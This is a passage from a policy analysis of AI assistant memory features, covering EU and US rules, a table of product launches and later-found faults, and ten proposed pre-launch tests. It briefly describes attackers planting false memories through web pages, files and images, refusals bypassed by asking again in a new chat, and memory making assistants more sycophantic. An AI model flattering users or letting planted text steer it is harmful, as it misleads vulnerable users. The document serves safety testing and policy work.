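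The rules on general-purpose models do require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks and mentions personalised targeting. They report their assessments to the Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

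But the duty applies to the model, and memory is mostly software built around the model. A company could meet the duty by testing the model on blank accounts, then rebuild the memory system without releasing a new model. The code also addresses manipulation of whole populations, a much larger scale than an assistant telling one user she can skip her medication.

### California's two chatbot laws

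California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), in force since January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". Its definition is broader than the name suggests and covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Memory is an obvious way to sustain such a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that general-purpose products may face continuing uncertainty about whether they are covered. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says that some probably are.

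SB 243 doesn't require an assessment before launch. It does require companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm and to publish details of it. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

That committee was analysing a second law, known as Adam's Law, which goes much further than the first. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, counts any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance" as a substantial modification. A rebuild like OpenAI's in June 2026 would almost certainly qualify.

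The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. The company must summarise the results of its evaluations and describe its methods, including which public benchmarks it used. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. These requirements are far more specific about testing than the GDPR.

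The law also deals with memory directly:

- For children under 16, memory must be off, and only a parent can turn it on.
- For those aged 16 and 17, a company may provide memory by default only if it has effective guardrails against memory weakening its safety measures.
- If a company doesn't determine users' ages, it must apply the children's settings to everyone, and it can't change them until it knows that the user is an adult.

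ChatGPT's memory is currently on by default for teenagers. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to turn it off.

The definition of memory has a large exception for information needed to "enable user preferences". It presumably allows a note that a child likes football, but it may also allow many of the desires and preferences that ChatGPT saved in the audit. The exception for children's safety makes more sense. It would let a chatbot remember that a child had talked about suicide, whereas a simple ban on memory would not.

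In the assessment, a company might test the assistant only with memory off, because that is the default for younger children, even though parents can turn it on. The law does not expressly require a test with a full memory.

Outsiders will not see the assessment itself, but they will see more than they do with a DPIA. The company must publish a child safety policy. Independent auditors will check compliance, and the company must post a high-level summary of each audit. The first audits of existing products are due by the start of 2029. The company needs a new audit before a substantial modification only if its own assessment shows an increased risk. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032.

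Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, they could seek up to $50 million. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the company broke the rules on memory settings or crisis responses, but not simply because the assessment was missing.

The law requires much less for adults. A company that bars children and properly checks ages doesn't have to do the assessment. This exemption could apply to Claude, which is for adults only, but Anthropic would need more than users' word for their age.

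### Other American rules

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws mostly share rules on disclosure, minors, crises and false claims to professional qualifications (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New York added a stricter law in October, which bans 12 kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18 from January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Courts could order a company to shut down the chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Neither account of the New York law mentions a duty to test before launch.

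For adults, the closest American equivalent of a DPIA is the risk assessment required by state privacy law. California regulations that took effect in January 2026 require many businesses to complete one before they begin processing sensitive personal information, and several other states have similar rules. No federal law appears to require companies to test memory features, so much of the enforcement happens after people are hurt, as in the suits that eight attorneys general brought against OpenAI under state consumer protection law.

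### Harms a privacy assessment can miss

A DPIA suits some of the failures in these launches very well. Others are at best on its edge:

| Harm | Does a DPIA cover it? | Does Adam's Law cover it, for children? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving health details nobody asked it to save | Yes | If the intrusion on privacy is serious enough |
| Revealing a true fact to the wrong person | Yes | If the intrusion on privacy is serious enough |
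| Theft of the record, or false entries planted in it | Yes, as failures of security and accuracy | If it could foreseeably harm a child |
| More sycophantic answers | Not clearly | Partly, through psychological harm and excessive flattery |
| Weaker refusals of harmful requests | Not clearly | Largely, including the guardrails for ages 16 and 17 |

Article 35 defines a DPIA as an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data", and nothing in its list of contents would prompt a privacy lawyer to compare the model's answers with memory on and off. There is still a reasonable argument that a DPIA should cover the last two rows, and a careful company could include them. The article also refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, and an assistant that gives worse advice because of a stored profile is harming someone by processing their data.

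A memory can satisfy every privacy rule and still do harm. Suppose the assistant saves, with Nora's explicit consent, that she thinks she can skip her medication on race day. The note is accurate, encrypted and easy to delete, and nobody else ever sees it, but the assistant may still agree with her in the next chat. True notes that weaken a model's refusals can also do harm without breaking any privacy rule.

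California's legislators considered sycophancy when they wrote the law. The committee's analysis quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose. The June draft would have required measures against "excessively sycophantic" responses, which it defined in terms of validating what users want in order to keep them engaged. The final law instead targets "excessive praise or flattery". An assistant that agrees with a teenager's mistake without offering any praise might not break that rule, but the experiments on memory mostly measured this kind of agreement.

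## What a standard for memory features should require before launch

None of the companies in the table below appears to have published, before launch, a test of whether memory made its assistant's answers less safe. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports the newest faults in the table. In June and July 2026, the researchers gave five assistants details about two invented people, then checked what each assistant kept, showed and deleted.

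| Launch | Tests the company described | Results it published | Default | Fault found later | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories, February 2024 | Unspecified steps on bias and sensitive facts | A study of bias linked to names, eight months later | On | Sensitive notes nobody had asked for; false notes from web pages and files | Dash and colleagues; Rehberger |
| Windows Recall, first design, May 2024 | Early internal testing of how people used it | None on security | On | Common malware could copy the whole record | Beaumont |
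| Windows Recall, second design, September 2024 | Attack tests by Microsoft and an outside firm, and a review of possible harms | The design, but no test results | Off | Malware could copy data once the user had unlocked it | Hagenah |
| ChatGPT chat-history memory, April 2025 | None | None | On outside Europe, for people who already had memory on | A profile users couldn't open; worse sycophancy in some cases | Willison; OpenAI |
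| Gemini chat-history memory, August 2025 | None | None | On | Remembered facts in e-mails to other people | Jarin and colleagues |
| Claude memory for individuals, October 2025 | Harmful patterns, over-accommodation, ways round safeguards | None | Off, later on | Details Claude had refused to give were available in a new chat; an image could plant false facts | Common Sense Media; Rehberger |
| Gemini Personal Intelligence, January 2026 | "Extensive" testing to reduce mistakes | Eight kinds of error, without rates | Off | None that outsiders have reported | – |
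| ChatGPT memory rebuild, June 2026 | Recall, preferences and the passage of time | Three scores | On | Facts that came back after deletion | Jarin and colleagues |

For the last row, the ChatGPT accounts may have had the older memory system, because OpenAI was still releasing the rebuilt one during the audit.

Companies mostly tested whether memory was useful, or said they had tested its safety but gave no results. Outsiders found nearly all the faults. A standard should require companies to look for such faults themselves, and to let outsiders check the results, before most users get the feature.

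### Published proposals

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, July 2026) argues that companies should govern memory as a separate safety boundary rather than as an extension of the chat history. Every memory would have a type, a limited scope, a time limit and a label giving its source. Companies would test for planted memories, privacy leaks and the effects of outdated facts. The paper also recommends "stop-ship" criteria for AI systems in general, which are failure rates that would block a release. It suggests what to measure, such as how often planted text reaches a later session, but doesn't set thresholds.

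Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives five design principles and credits Rehberger and two other researchers with reporting the cases behind them. One principle is that ordinary software should control access to memories, because instructions to a model do not reliably block access. Another is that the system should check a memory again before using it, since a memory that was safe to save can become outdated. Microsoft's separate guidance for developers, *Manage agentic memory safety*, lists measures of progress, such as the share of memory changes that a company logs in full, but sets no targets.

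The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security standards, is closer to a checklist. It has three levels of strictness and 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, one of which covers memory. OWASP says the standard is not a governance framework, so a company still has to decide who can stop a launch. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes free OWASP software that screens everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory.

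The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting views on AI agents in spring 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that most respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of starting a new one. Respondents often gave persistent memory as one reason agents need extra rules.

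Academic proposals have concentrated on the technical design of memory systems. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a layer of software between the model and its memory, because a model with unrestricted access both writes the memories and judges whether they are sound. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that deleting a fact should also delete everything derived from it, and that a company should be able to trace and undo the effects of a bad memory.

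Most of this work is about security. It covers attackers in detail but has little on an assistant that agrees with a user's mistake or a teenager who asks again in a new chat.

### Ten requirements

The last column of the next table names the published proposal or method behind each requirement, if there is one. The pass marks and the choice of who can stop the launch are new proposals. "Below 1%" means that the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate, not just the measured rate, is below 1%.

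| Requirement | What to measure | Pass mark | Who can stop the launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A written rule on what the system may store and infer | How often the system breaks the rule in scripted chats | Below 1%, and never for passwords, card numbers or ID numbers | Head of privacy | Microsoft |
| 2. The same safety tests with memory empty and full | Rise in harmful answers, misplaced disclosures and sycophancy | Rise below 1 percentage point, or 3 for sycophancy | Head of safety testing | Guo and colleagues (method) |
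| 3. Simulated users over many sessions, including people in crisis and minors | Share of histories with a seriously unsafe reply | Below 1% before the first stage and 0.1% before general release | Clinical lead or child-safety lead | Kasneci and Kasneci |
| 4. Attacks through outside content | Share of attacks that leave a false memory | Below 1% | Head of security | Kasneci and Kasneci; Microsoft |
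| 5. An outside audit of real entries | Share of entries that are sensitive and that the user hadn't agreed to | Below 1% before general release | Outside auditor | Dash and colleagues (method) |
| 6. Proof that deletion reaches derived data | Share of deleted facts the assistant can still give | Below 1% | Head of privacy | Jarin and colleagues; *Always-On Agents* |
| 7. Defaults and notices | Share of remembered facts users can see, and share of test users who can find and delete one | 95% and 90% | Head of privacy | Jarin and colleagues; Microsoft |
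| 8. A staged rollout with written stopping conditions | Serious incidents, compared with a group without memory | No stopping condition met | Manager on duty | Kasneci and Kasneci (stop-ship criteria) |
| 9. Publication | Whether outsiders can read every result above | Complete on launch day | Head of safety testing | New |
| 10. Retesting after changes | Whether the results belong to the version on release | Every mark passed again | Head of safety testing | Kasneci and Kasneci |

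Nobody listed in the fourth column should report to the person responsible for the launch date. The chief executive could overrule them, but only in writing, and the company would have to publish the decision with the test results. The OpenAI testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had no power to stop it.

### What the system may keep

The rule has to be in writing and precise enough to test, which OpenAI's 2024 promise about sensitive details wasn't.

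Microsoft's guidance is a good starting point because it blocks passwords, payment data and government IDs. For health, race, religion and politics, the system may save what the user explicitly provides but may not infer anything. That would still let it save Nora's epilepsy, which she explicitly mentioned when she asked for a training plan. Claude's current default is better because it saves sensitive memories only if the user allows them. The rule should also cover hints, such as regular appointments at a neurology clinic, and state whether the company keeps separate safety notes about people in crisis.

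The test would use 1,000 scripted chats in which someone mentions a sensitive fact in passing. The system would pass if it wrongly saved at most four of these facts, which would put the upper limit on its rate of wrongly saved facts at about 0.9%. It would also have to save facts when users ask it to.

### How many prompts are enough

OpenAI had already launched chat-history memory when it reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The second requirement would make companies compare an assistant's answers with memory on and off before launch.

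The size of such a test depends on the size of the effect. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, memories of a single invented user raised the share of harmful answers from 1.4% to 5.8%. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large at the usual 5% significance level. If it uses different prompts with memory empty and full, it needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.014 × 0.986 + 0.058 × 0.942) / (0.058 − 0.014)² ≈ 280

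prompts in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket is the random variation in the two results, and the divisor is the square of the difference between them. The formula is a little optimistic when failures are rare, and a standard correction raises the figure to about 320.

Running the same prompts in both conditions takes fewer. Some prompts are harder for a model to refuse than others, and with separate sets, one set may happen to contain more of the hard ones. Pairing removes that source of error, because only prompts whose outcome changes count as evidence. If *b* is the share of prompts that fail only with memory and *c* the share that fail only without it, the company needs

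*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)²

pairs. If every prompt that fails without memory also fails with it, *b* is 4.4%, *c* is zero and the answer is about 170. If memory also turns half of the original failures into refusals, the answer is about 230.

A test that finds no significant difference isn't necessarily a pass. With 50 prompts in each condition, the company would expect about one failure without memory and three with it, and would almost always report that memory had no significant effect. A rule based on significance would therefore reward small tests. That's why the pass mark limits how large the true rise could be. If memory has no real effect and 2% of prompts change outcome by chance, showing that the rise is below one percentage point takes about

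(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,200

pairs. Sycophancy has a looser mark of three points because it is much more common, and a one-point limit would need several times as many prompts.

The prompts should also cover many users, because answers for one user draw on the same memories and so tend to fail together. With *m* prompts per user and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many prompts as it would with one prompt per user. If *ρ* is 0.05, 20 prompts per user nearly doubles the number needed, while five adds 20%.

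A company whose assistant fails the test may not have to retrain its model. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested two ways of controlling which memories reach the model and how the system words them. The two methods cut failures such as sycophancy and misplaced disclosure by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points compared with inserting the memories unchanged. How to do this without losing the benefits of memory is unresolved, so the company should measure helpful uses of memory in the same test.

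### Months of simulated conversation

Reviewers need whole conversation histories to test the third requirement, because a single prompt can't show a delusion growing over several weeks, or a teenager getting around a refusal by asking again in a new chat, as Common Sense Media's testers did with Claude.

The simulated users should include someone entering a manic episode, someone with an eating disorder, and teenagers of different ages. They should also include people who only appear to be at risk, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses, so that the company notices if the assistant becomes too cautious. Testers would run each history with memory on and again with it off. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring whether safeguards survive attacks of more than 50 turns, which would suit this test well. A model could judge most of the replies, with clinicians checking a sample.

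Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰,

and this is still 5% when *p* is about 1%. If 100 million people each made one request of the tested kind in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean a million unsafe answers.

Most people never make such requests, but many still do. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 150,000 out of 100 million people would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. If each had one relevant exchange, 1,500 of them would get an unsafe answer at a 1% failure rate, and at most 150 would at the stricter mark for general release, 0.1%. Reaching that mark takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Lowering the limit to one person a week would take about 450,000 runs, so testing before launch can't replace monitoring afterwards.

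### Text from outside

Web pages, files and images have been used to plant false memories in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the fourth requirement is to test the memory feature against attackers who revise their text when an attack fails. Microsoft recommends that the test include instructions that take effect only later and commands split across several sessions.

The test should also include innocent text. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text with phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 65% of 83 personal details, up from 40%, and Claude stored 47%, up from 31%. Someone could easily cause this by pasting in a friend's e-mail for a summary.

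The 1% limit applies to the whole product, so a company could meet it even if its model often saves false preferences, as recent models did in laboratory attacks. The software can block anything from outside text from being saved until the user confirms it. The company should also count the good memories it loses this way. To keep more of them, *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes labelling each claim separately instead of accepting or rejecting a whole text.

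### Real entries and real deletion

The outside audit has to take place during the first stage of the rollout, because there are no real entries to check until people use the feature. The second stage could begin only if the auditors found, in a random sample of 2,000 entries, no more than 12 that were sensitive and that the user hadn't agreed to.

ChatGPT's saved memories would have failed this standard. Dash and colleagues audited 2,050 entries and found that at least 60, or about 3%, were sensitive and had been saved without a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a separate audit of health information, found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of entries without an explicit request. Both audits appeared about two years or more after the feature launched.

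The audit by Jarin and colleagues is the best example of how to test deletion. They deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. In the accounts where the invented people had just chatted, ChatGPT still gave the detail in 26.7% of answers, Copilot in 23.8% and the companion chatbot Replika in 13.4%. Claude did so in 0.6%, and Gemini never did. In the accounts with pasted reminders, Copilot's rate was 1.9% and Gemini's was 7.9%. These differences suggest that two invented people are too few to rank the companies, although ChatGPT was above 25% in both sets of accounts.

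Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. The researchers used unusual details to prevent this, but that is hard to do for facts like diet or sexual orientation. A company should also ask the assistant the same questions from an account that never contained the facts, and subtract the number it gets right from the original count.

The company also has to show where the copies went, because a fact may still be on the server even if the assistant doesn't mention it. TianPan.co's blog post *The Third Copy* (2026) gives the example of a system that splits a user's text into ten searchable pieces, then later relabels two and copies another into a backup index, so a routine deletion removes perhaps seven. Storing less in the first place would help. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored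 memory once nobody needs it.

### What users see, and what happens if something goes wrong

Users can only correct memories they can see. In the ordinary chat accounts, ChatGPT's visible list contained 40% of the 83 details, but Jarin and colleagues found that it had stored 81%. Claude did better, storing 31% of the details and showing 25%, while Gemini and Copilot showed none. All four would have failed the 95% mark.

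Jarin and colleagues want regulators to encourage companies to leave memory off until the user turns it on. That is the safest default, and European law may require it for sensitive data. For adults' ordinary preferences, it seems reasonable to allow memory to be on by default if the user has first seen a clear notice with an equally clear way to refuse. Memory should still be off by default for connected mailboxes, sensitive topics and children's accounts. The company should test the notice on ordinary people, since a setting that one in five can't find gives those people little control.

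Several of these launches came in stages, but the companies didn't say in advance what would make them stop. A company could commit to pausing if one user's memories appear in another's account, or if signs of mental health crises rise 10% more among users with the memory feature than among a randomly chosen group without it. The manager on duty should be able to pause the rollout without anyone else's approval.

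Withdrawing a memory system is harder than withdrawing a model. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in April 2025, the flattering answers largely stopped. But if a faulty memory system has written false notes for a month, those notes remain after the company restores the old software. Each note therefore needs a label showing which version wrote it, as Microsoft's guidance also recommends, so that engineers can find and remove the bad ones. The company should practise this before the first stage.

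### Publishing and repeating the tests

Microsoft, Anthropic and Google all disclosed something useful about their reviews, but without failure rates, outsiders couldn't judge whether the features were ready. A launch report should give the number of test prompts, the length of the simulated histories, and the failure rates with memory on and off, including failures the company fixed. It could omit the exact wording of attacks that still work.

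Test results from an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Under the tenth requirement, OpenAI's 2026 rebuild and Anthropic's change to project memory would each have needed a full retest, and any new model would need one too.

Companies change their assistants too often to repeat every test after each change. A short automated test of 300 paired prompts would be enough for minor updates. To identify larger updates, companies could use the definition of a substantial modification in California's new law on children's chatbots.

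### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection, but the computing is fairly cheap. Suppose a company simulates 3,000 people in crisis and 3,000 minors for 50 sessions each, with and without memory. At 20,000 tokens a session and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, this comes to

6,000 × 50 × 2 × 20,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $60,000.

People would cost more, especially clinicians and outside auditors. OpenAI or Google could easily pay for them, but a small start-up might not be able to. The standard could require less of small companies, much as OWASP has levels and California delays audits for companies with lower revenue. That would protect competition but leave the start-up's users less protected, even though they can be harmed just as much as ChatGPT's users.

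Some harms will appear only in real use, however good the simulation is. A model playing a lonely teenager may not behave like one. The staged rollout is meant to catch what the simulations miss, but it works much less well for rare or slow problems than for common ones. If memory seriously harms one user in 100,000, a first stage of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of including no such case. A rollout lasting a few months also can't show what happens to people who have confided in an assistant for five years.

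Delay also harms people, because they would wait longer for benefits such as better health advice or safer replies in a crisis. Much of the testing could happen while engineers are still building the feature, and the audit fits into a trial as long as OpenAI's first, which lasted eleven weeks. The standard might add only a few weeks for a feature that passes, but a feature that fails could be months late, as Recall was. The people it would have helped in the meantime are hard to count because they never find out that it would have helped them. Companies could reasonably release narrow safety notes earlier, after testing them separately.

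An outside audit can invade privacy, since strangers would read notes about illnesses and marriages. Auditors can avoid most of this by using invented people, as Jarin and colleagues did, or records that users have chosen to donate. They can also have a model read the entries and report only totals. But invented people can't show what real users confide, donors may differ from other users, and a model will mislabel some entries. Donated records also contain facts about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part.

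The pass marks are the easiest part to criticize, because the evidence doesn't show that 1% is acceptable and 2% isn't. They are still better than unstated limits, which a company can quietly change after seeing its results. Anyone can also multiply the stated rate by the number of people affected to estimate how much harm a company is prepared to accept. The baseline for the second requirement, at least, isn't arbitrary, because it is the company's own assistant with memory off.

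But a rate gives equal weight to very different failures. A seriously unsafe reply to a suicidal teenager is much worse than one that gives an adult bad advice about cold medication. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that benchmark scores can be used to justify release while missing the failures that matter most. Companies would also start designing for the test, and their scores would gradually reveal less about ordinary use. Keeping some test histories secret and replacing them every year would slow this down. Someone outside the companies would have to write them, and no organisation has that job yet.
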